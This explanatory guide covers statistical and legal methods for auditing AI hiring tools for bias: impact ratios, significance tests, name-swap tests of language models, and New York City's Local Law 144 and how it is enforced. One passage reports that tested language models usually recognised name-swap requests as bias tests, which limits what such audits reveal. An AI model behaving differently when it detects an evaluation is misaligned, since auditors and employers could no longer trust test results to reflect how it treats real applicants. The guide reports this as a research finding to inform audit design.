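If sex made no difference, z would be more than 1.96 from zero about one time in 20, and more than 3.6 from zero about one time in 3,000. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. In a 1977 jury selection case, the Supreme Court said that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations (a z of two or three) would make a claim of random selection suspect. For small groups, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than the z-test.

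The impact ratio and the z-test can disagree:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 800 | 0.75 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 of 25 | 6 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 48,000 of 100,000 | 0.96 | 8.9 | No | Yes |

With 25 men and 20 women, the ratio means little. If one more woman and one fewer man had passed, it would have been 0.97. But a z of 0.7 does not show that the process is fair either, because a test on so few people would usually miss a real difference of that size.

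With 100,000 people in each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference, and the parties would argue instead about whether two percentage points matter. An employer would call the difference trivial, while a claimant would say that 2,000 more women would have passed at the men's rate. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts have no fixed formula and consider both the size of a difference and its statistical significance.

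### Why 0.8 is not a safe harbour

An impact ratio of 0.8 or more satisfies the four-fifths rule, but it has never been proof that a company complies with the law, although many companies treat it that way.

*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the 80% rule to a panel of 32 professionals that advised California's employment commission in 1971. The state published the rule in its guidelines the following year, and four federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. Validating a selection method was expensive, so the agencies needed a simple way to decide which employers to pursue. In their questions and answers, the agencies call it a "rule of thumb" and deny that it tolerates discrimination of up to 20%.

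Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not show adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The rule does not cover age or disability.

Courts are not bound by the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets failed a drug test based on hair samples, compared with about 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, but the appeals court still found that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference was statistically significant. An employer can therefore have to justify a test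 that satisfies the rule.

The officers' case also shows how much an audit's result depends on whether the auditor compares pass rates or failure rates. The agencies give the example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact.

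The four-fifths rule can flag a small gap in hiring rates at a highly selective employer and miss a much larger gap at a less selective one. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet if Black applicants were hired at the white rate, the first employer would hire only 0.5 more of every 100 Black applicants, and the second would hire 17 more.

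The rule has nevertheless spread well beyond employment. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe how developers built the ratio into general fairness software, where it has lost its legal meaning. The EEOC plans to repeal its part of the 1978 guidelines, but the repeal would not remove the ratio from that software. An auditor can still report the ratio, but should always include the numbers of people and the z-test result with it.

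### Examine combined groups

Suppose 500 people from each of four groups apply, and the system passes 40% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 34% of Black women. It therefore passes 45% of men and 42% of women, and 45% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. In both comparisons the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.93, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the ratio of Black women's pass rate to that of white women or Black men is 34 ÷ 50, or 0.68, and the difference has a z-score of about 5.

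The federal agencies thought such a result unlikely and did not require employers to look for it, but DCWP does. US courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can combine race and sex discrimination in one claim. In 1976 a federal judge in Missouri ruled that Black women suing General Motors could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. In 1980 an appeals court accepted a combined claim in a different case.

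Groups defined by both sex and race are often very small. In one of DCWP's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women pass, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more had passed, the ratio would have been 0.90. A small group can also distort every other group's ratio. If three of its four members happen to pass, it can have the highest pass rate, which the auditor then uses as the baseline for the other groups.

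Ferrara proposes matching the test to the size of the group, with ordinary significance tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones. An auditor should also calculate the smallest disparity the audit is likely to detect. With 100 men and 100 women and pass rates of around 30%, a significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points.

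Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each at the 5% significance threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This makes real disparities harder to find, so the auditor should choose the most important comparisons before seeing the data.

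### Look for the cause

An auditor who finds a disparity still has to find its cause. For the CV screener, the women's impact ratio is 0.76, with a z-score of 4.3. If the auditor separates applicants with career gaps from those without, there is no difference between the sexes in either group, which suggests that the penalty for gaps causes the disparity. The auditor could confirm this by removing the gaps from copies of the rejected CVs and scoring them again.

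Real models have many overlapping inputs, and the auditor may not be able to see inside them. Ferrara describes a method for auditing such models. The auditor removes the part of the ranking that the job-related inputs can explain, does the same for the protected characteristic, and then measures whether the two remainders are associated. If they are, people with the same relevant qualifications are getting different results.

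The result of adjusting for job-related inputs depends on which inputs the auditor accepts as job-related. If the auditor accepts career gaps, the CV screener will appear to have no bias against women. The employer should therefore have evidence that each accepted input is job-related, and the auditor should report the disparity both before and after the adjustment.

A model can also treat men and women differently even when their pass rates are equal. One input might raise women's scores while another lowers them, so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara's test for this calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the person's sex from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the sexes differently.

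Selection rates also don't measure accuracy, as Raghavan and Kim point out. A vendor with performance data can check how many good accountants of each sex its model would have rejected. The check only works for people an employer hired, since nobody knows how well the others would have performed.

### Set the date of the next audit

DCWP requires a new audit at least once a year. A year is a sensible maximum interval anywhere, but a new version of the model, a different pass mark, a new type of job, or a recruitment campaign that changes who applies should trigger an audit sooner. The employer should keep each year's counts, because three years of data may be enough to test a group that was too small to test in any single year.

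### Changing only the name on a CV

An employer that has not yet used a language model on applicants has no selection rates to compare, but it can test the model with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name or pronoun. Economists developed this method to test human employers. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, invented applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more calls from employers than those with distinctively Black names.

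The auditor should use many names, because any one name can also suggest a social class or an age. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and added common surnames from the census. Even then, *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that names are a coarse signal of race and also signal social class.

Only the pairs in which the model treats the two CVs differently carry information about bias. McNemar's test compares them:

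χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's CV succeeds, and c is the number in which only the second group's does. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, so the result is about 186.

Changing the names on CVs tests for something different from a comparison of selection rates. It would not detect a problem with the CV screener, because changing a name from Emily to Greg leaves the career gap in place. But if changing the name changes the result, the applicant has evidence of disparate treatment, even if the selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule. A model that accepts 50% of CVs with men's names and 48% of the same CVs with women's names has an impact ratio of 0.96, which satisfies the rule, but some women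 could still argue that they were denied an interview because of their names.

### What recent tests of language models found

Tests published in 2025 often found a preference for women. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) had five language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. An auditor who looked only at race or only at sex could have missed the penalty for Black men.

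David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. He showed each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, so position mattered more than sex. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" after a name slightly improved a candidate's chances.

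Gao and colleagues compared their results with a 2022 field experiment on human employers at 108 large US companies. That experiment found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names, smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Among the later models, the gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, but seven others in favour of Black names remain significant.

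The most careful recent test found almost no bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 basic profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, with 40 pairs of first names and surnames. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

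This finding of no bias would be uninformative if the test could not have detected bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the data. Their method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size an earlier experiment had reported, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

They also found that the models could usually identify a bias test. When four CVs were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This does not prove that they were hiding a preference, because they also ranked the candidates equal when only a hobby differed. But it does mean that an auditor learns little about how a model ranks real applicants by comparing CVs that differ only in the name. Vohra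 and Ravikiran avoided the problem by varying the candidates' qualifications and balancing them across races, so that no single request looked like a test.

*Beyond the Name* shows that order effects can look like severe discrimination in a side-by-side test. The researchers gave nine open models pairs of CVs for jobs in Sydney. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly chose the CV they saw first, and the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

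An employer should take a position effect seriously even if it isn't racial in itself. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, an advantage for the first name on the list can become an ethnic disparity, because surnames in different groups tend to start with different letters. Shuffling the order for each request removes this risk.

The results also depend on which cues indicate a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), by Tonneau and colleagues, used 14.8 million prompts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. This may help explain why Tan and colleagues' results from Singapore, where the cues were hobbies and languages,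 differ from those of tests that used names.

A name alone thus seems to have little effect on recent models' outputs, and the effect often favours women or Black applicants. This is reassuring about the crudest kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether a model will be biased with a particular employer's prompt, job and applicants. An employer should test its own system with several demographic cues, in the format it uses, and check that the test can detect a disparity introduced on purpose.

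### How an audit can mislead

In some circumstances, DCWP allows a vendor to combine results from all its customers. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine of them pass 30% of each group, and the tenth passes 30% of men but only 12% of women. The pooled ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.94, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40.

Pooling data from several employers can also create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose one employer has 800 male and 200 female applicants and passes half of each group, while another has 200 male and 800 female applicants and passes a tenth of each. Neither has a disparity, but together they pass 42% of men and 18% of women. An employer should therefore ask the vendor for figures on its own applicants, and an auditor should compare applicants for the same job before combining results across jobs.

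**Missing demographics.** Many applicants leave the form blank, and DCWP's method excludes them from the ratios. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women passed. Suppose 160 of another 400 applicants, who did not state their sex, also passed. The true ratio would be 0.94 if all 400 were women and 0.68 if all were men. An auditor should report such a range whenever the unknown group is large, and check whether its members pass at an unusual rate.

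**Inferred race.** Wrong guesses about applicants' race usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a system passes 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the auditor will measure pass rates of 38% and 32%, a ratio of 0.84. Errors that are not random can also exaggerate a disparity. This can happen if the method misses Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods and they pass more often than other Black applicants. The auditor should check the estimates against applicants who did state their race.

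A vendor can test a model's scores, but applicants are affected by how recruiters use them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If recruiters interview only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The audit should therefore cover the cut-off that recruiters use.

Having a person make the final decision may not correct a biased score. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. An employer needs to compare the recommendations with the recruiters' decisions to see how often the recruiters disagree, and about which candidates.

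An audit covers only the version the auditor tested. Across successive OpenAI models, Gao and colleagues found a preference for white names, then a smaller one for Black names, and then no significant gap. A vendor that switches its product to a newer language model could therefore reverse a bias without any change visible to its customers. The employer should have the vendor commit to a specific model version and announce any change, and should keep a set of test CVs to run through each new version before recruiters use it.

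## What New York City's compulsory audits have shown

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require employers to commission independent bias audits of commercial hiring software and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023, so it is the best available test of whether compulsory public audits work. Few employers have published an audit, and it is hard to tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

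### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city, including remote jobs attached to an office there. They must do three things:

1. Have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before they use it.
2. Publish a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of their website.
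3. Tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand that they will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nonetheless calls the requirement a right to opt out.

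The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, separately and combined. It does not cover age or disability, and the law sets no passing score. Suppose the employer with the CV screener also hires accountants in Manhattan. The impact ratio for women in its audit would be 0.76. Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the screener unchanged once it had published that figure and notified candidates, but the ordinary discrimination statutes would still apply.

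A tool is covered if it uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The CV screener is therefore covered if it rejects applicants automatically, but not if a recruiter treats its score as one of five equally important factors, even if the disparity is the same.

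Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but they found it unclear whether the city would count each applicant separately, which could make the total far higher. Only the employer or employment agency is liable, even if a vendor built the tool.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as job applicants would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

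These counts are probably a little low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of shop or warehouse staff may behave differently.

The larger problem is that outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no public audit. The employer might not use such a tool. It might use one but have decided that the score does not outweigh other factors, which the law lets it judge for itself. Or it might be breaking the law, for instance by hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check these claims.

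Several clients of one lawyer interviewed for ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* dropped their plans for an audit after DCWP settled the definition in April 2023, reasoning that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. Some of them may be right, but a recruiter who formally makes the decision may still follow a biased recommendation, as Wilson and colleagues found.

Some employers avoided the law by no longer using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters were, which nobody audits.

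### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published any.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one group with an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, and suspected that employers were hiding their bad results. The findings differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. An audit can report up to 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and the 14 combinations. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of each other, about half of the audits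 reporting all 23 would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex.

Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which is better evidence that employers hide results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

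The published figures are often hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could have been if all the unknown applicants had belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones.

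An auditor may use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these reports, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores favour no group except by chance, so auditing them does not show how the tool treats real people.

Real data can also be uninformative, because employers may pool their figures with those of a vendor's other customers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably included results from the same underlying analyses. A rejected JetBlue applicant could not tell from the audits how the airline's own applicants had fared.

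Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The city's formula cannot produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one. Many employers may also have missed the annual deadline. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. The city told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

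DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that seldom looks for violations and loses most complaints will have little evidence of non-compliance. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These include training staff to handle complaints, monitoring whether employers renew their audits, and asking the city's technology office for help. But it resisted investigating why so few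 people complain and looking for unreported violations, which would have done the most to reach employers without audits.

That may change under new leadership. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine to run DCWP. Levine led the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it brought the Rite Aid case. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that algorithmic decision-making is one of DCWP's priorities and that the agency now has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools before DCWP asks. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly reported fine under Local Law 144.

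The law has not changed. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of these tools' effects, but only on the city's own employees.

### Who pays the auditor and who supplies the data

DCWP's rules disqualify an auditor who helped build, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. The audit fee does not count as one. The employer or vendor therefore chooses the auditor, pays for the work and can hire someone else the following year.

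Research on pollution audits suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, economists assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. New York has none of these safeguards. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

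Even an honest auditor depends on data from the client, and the law gives auditors no right to demand it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, mainly auditors, who described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that an audit may leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses this. An employer could leave out the months when its tool performed worst.

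The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some firms only calculate the required ratios, while others also advise clients on how to improve their systems. An auditor who has recommended a change may be reluctant to report the following year that it failed. Nine interviewees said they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients, although Local Law 144 does not mention it.

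Auditors have an interest in this debate, since stricter enforcement would bring them more work. Timko and Schmidt warn employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

### Whether the law has achieved anything

Groves (2024) concludes in *Code & conduct* that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. The law's designers expected applicants to avoid biased employers, which would push employers towards fairer tools. But the Cornell students seldom found the audits, despite being trained to look for them. An applicant who found one would see a table of ratios with little explanation, and no figures for the human recruiters who might otherwise assess applicants.

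Auditors told Groves that the law had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards, and one called it "the first pancake", which is always bad but makes the later ones better. These claims are plausible, but the auditors sell the service the law requires, and nobody has measured whether hiring became fairer. That would require comparable figures from before and after the law, including from employers that never published an audit.

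The law created a small auditing profession. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria that practising auditors developed from the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software their firm built to automate the required tests. But no organization licenses these auditors or disciplines those who do poor work.

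The audits have also produced a public record of how some hiring tools treat different groups, where almost none existed before. Outsiders have done most of the work of preserving it, because the city has no central collection of audits and some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies and published the data. They recommend requiring employers to register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, which would also make missing audits easier to spot.

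Local Law 144 has influenced other laws less than its supporters hoped. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, trace Connecticut's new rules on hiring tools partly to the New York law, but Connecticut kept the notices and left out the compulsory audits. Its rules let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to publish the results.

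### How plaintiffs can use a published audit

A published audit can supply much of what a claimant needs for the first step of a disparate-impact case. It identifies a practice, gives the rates for each group and shows that the employer knew about them. Claimants normally cannot get these figures until they sue, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would require them to allege specific facts about causation from the start.

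Publishing an audit also makes it harder for an employer to argue that the software hardly affected its decisions, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. This may be why one employer in the Cornell study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. A vendor that denies its software makes hiring decisions, as Workday does, has a similar problem.

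A ratio above 0.8 offers limited comfort. The summary must include the number of applicants as well as the rates, so a claimant's expert can check whether a difference that satisfies the four-fifths rule is still statistically significant.

The employer can challenge the figures if they come from pooled data, or if its own pass mark was far from the median. An older or disabled applicant would get little help from an audit that covers only sex and race. But applicants outside New York could also use a published audit. If the employer uses the CV screener in both Manhattan and Newark, a woman rejected in Newark could cite the New York ratio of 0.76 in a claim under New Jersey's rules, though she would still need evidence about applicants there.

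No federal rule protects an employer from liability in return for publishing an audit that a city requires. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers therefore advise clients to risk the city's penalty rather than publish an audit that plaintiffs could use as evidence. The risk of a penalty has been low while DCWP has seldom enforced the law, but a claimant could still obtain the unpublished audit in a lawsuit, and the city could then fine the employer as well.

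An employer can lawfully reduce the risk by testing the tool on its own applicants and correcting any disparity it cannot justify before commissioning the audit it must publish. The early tests may also become evidence unless attorney-client privilege protects them.

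## How to reduce a disparity without breaking the law

An audit has found that the CV screener passes 37% of men and 28% of women. The employer wants to narrow that difference without discriminating against men, which would be just as unlawful. It has six options. The first few deal with the cause of the disparity, while the last ones mostly limit its effects.

### From fixing the label to dropping the tool

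The employer should first check the data and the label. The screener learned to copy past hiring decisions, including any prejudice against mothers. The employer could retrain it to predict something closer to good work, such as how many errors an accountant makes in the first year. This is the safest correction legally, because the employer can defend it as a way to make the model more accurate. But the employer has error counts only for people it hired, few of whom had career gaps.

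If the label is sound, the employer can remove the penalty for employment gaps. The screener passes 650 of the 2,000 applicants, and gaps account for the whole difference between the sexes. A version that ignored gaps and still passed 650 people would pass about 325 men and 325 women. It would also lose any information gaps provide about rusty skills, so it may work better to replace that input with a short test of current accounting rules, which would measure those skills directly. The employer has to audit the new version too, since a model can infer a gap from the dates of two jobs.

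The third option is to retrain under a fairness constraint. Training normally looks for the weights that produce the fewest errors. An engineer can have it minimise this sum instead:

error rate + λ × difference between the groups' pass rates

The engineer uses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference. If λ is 0.5, a model with 20% errors and a nine-point difference scores 0.245. A model with 21% errors and a three-point difference scores 0.225, which is better because training minimizes the score. Training requires the sex of each person in the training data, but the finished model can score applicants without it.

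Engineers should check how the new model reduces the disparity. It may put less weight on career gaps, or it may have started to award points for attending a women's college, the reverse of Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Google's Gemini publicly overcorrected in 2024, when it generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color.

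The fourth option is to choose another model of similar accuracy, which needs a longer explanation below.

The employer can also lower the pass mark for everyone. If 65% of men and 57% of women passed at the lower mark, the impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.88. But the gap between their pass rates would still be eight percentage points, and recruiters would have almost twice as many people to interview.

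If nothing else reduces the disparity and the employer cannot justify it, the employer should stop using the screener. The employer would still face claims from people the screener had already rejected. The recruiters who took over might be no fairer, so the employer should measure their pass rates as well.

### Why models of equal accuracy differ

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and a model has to select 300 people. It finds 250 clearly strong candidates, 150 men and 100 women. That leaves 50 places for 150 borderline candidates, half of them women, who all have about the same chance of doing well. If the model gives 40 of those places to men, it selects 190 men and 110 women, an impact ratio of 0.58. If it gives 20 to men instead, it is just as accurate but selects 170 men and 130 women, a ratio of 0.76.

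Small, arbitrary details of training often determine who is selected. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, list several, including which part of the data the model learns from and the order of the examples. Varying these details can produce models that perform about equally well but select different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that this is directly relevant to the last step of a disparate-impact case, in which the claimant proposes an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

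A developer can search for such an alternative like this:

1. Set the lowest acceptable accuracy before looking at any disparities.
2. Retrain the model repeatedly with different random settings, and discard every version below that level.
3. Measure the disparity of each remaining version on data it did not train on, and keep the version with the smallest.
4. Stop when one more version is unlikely to improve the result enough to justify its cost.
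5. Test the chosen version again on fresh data.

The last step matters because the version with the smallest measured disparity was probably also a little lucky.

Critics say these searches could go on forever. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog complaining that nobody had proposed a limit, and they offer a rule for when to stop. If training another version costs $500 and the company values each percentage point cut from the disparity at $10,000, it should stop once it expects the next version to reduce the disparity by less than 0.05 points. The company can't know the expected reduction in advance, so Hays and colleagues devised a method to calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The company could show this calculation to a court.

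In tests of this search on public credit and housing data, each new version after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were already tiny after fewer than ten. The search therefore takes little computing for an ordinary scoring model. But it covers only repeated runs of the same procedure, and a better label might reduce the disparity far more than a thousand reruns. An employer that screens CVs with somebody else's language model cannot retrain it, but it can compare prompts in much the same way.

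For simple models that add up weighted inputs, random retraining may be unnecessary. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that either finds the least discriminatory model that meets the company's business constraints or shows that those constraints rule out any improvement.

### Two more failures in 500 hires

An employer once hired 1,000 men and 1,000 women without screening them, so it knows which of them did well. It uses their records to compare its current model with an alternative. Each model selects 500 people.

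| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Selected people who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 291 | 209 | 0.72 | 355 (71%) |
| Alternative | 269 | 231 | 0.86 | 353 (70.6%) |

The alternative selects 22 more women and produces two fewer successes. Whether it is a less discriminatory alternative depends on how close the two models' performance has to be, and the law has no settled answer. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that in lending, courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or merely able to serve the same purpose. It also lists three thresholds that recur in practice:

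- The alternative performs within one or two percentage points of the current model.
- It falls within the current model's margin of error.
- It is less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier version that the company was content to use.

The alternative easily meets the first two. Its success rate is 0.4 points lower than the current model's, and with 500 people the margin of error is about four points either way. Under the ordinary test, a court would probably accept it unless a failed hire was extraordinarily expensive. At $30,000 each, two more failures would cost $60,000. If the alternative's success rate were 67%, it would produce 20 fewer successes, and the employer would have a much better argument for keeping its current model.

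The employer would also have a better argument under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, because the claimant would lose if equal effectiveness was reasonably debatable. The margin of error would then weaken the women's case, because nobody could show that the two models are equally effective, even though nobody could show that the current one is better either. A larger test might settle the question, but usually only the employer has the data to run it.

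The burden a company must accept for an alternative is just as unsettled. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) says the alternative must be one the defendant could find without undue hardship. According to Hays and colleagues, the US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

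*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) would go further and make a defendant prove that it searched for alternatives before deploying the model. The reasoning is that a company can hardly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one would do less harm. This makes sense as policy, because the developer can search far more easily than a rejected applicant can. It is less convincing as a reading of Title VII, because Congress made the claimant responsible for proving that an alternative exists.

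### The ban on adjusting scores

The quickest way to equalise pass rates would be to add a few points to every woman's score. In US employment that is illegal.

During the 1980s, the federal employment service scored job seekers' aptitude tests by comparing each person with others of the same racial group. A Black applicant who outscored 70% of Black test-takers got the same score as a white applicant who outscored 70% of white test-takers, even if their raw scores were far apart. Congress ended this practice, called race norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even to employers who mean well or are trying to avoid a disparate-impact claim.

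It is unsettled whether a model's score for a CV counts as an employment-related test. An employer should assume it does, because treating applicants differently by sex would be disparate treatment anyway. The employer therefore cannot set a pass mark of 65 for women and 70 for men, or give the model each applicant's sex so that it makes the same adjustment invisibly.

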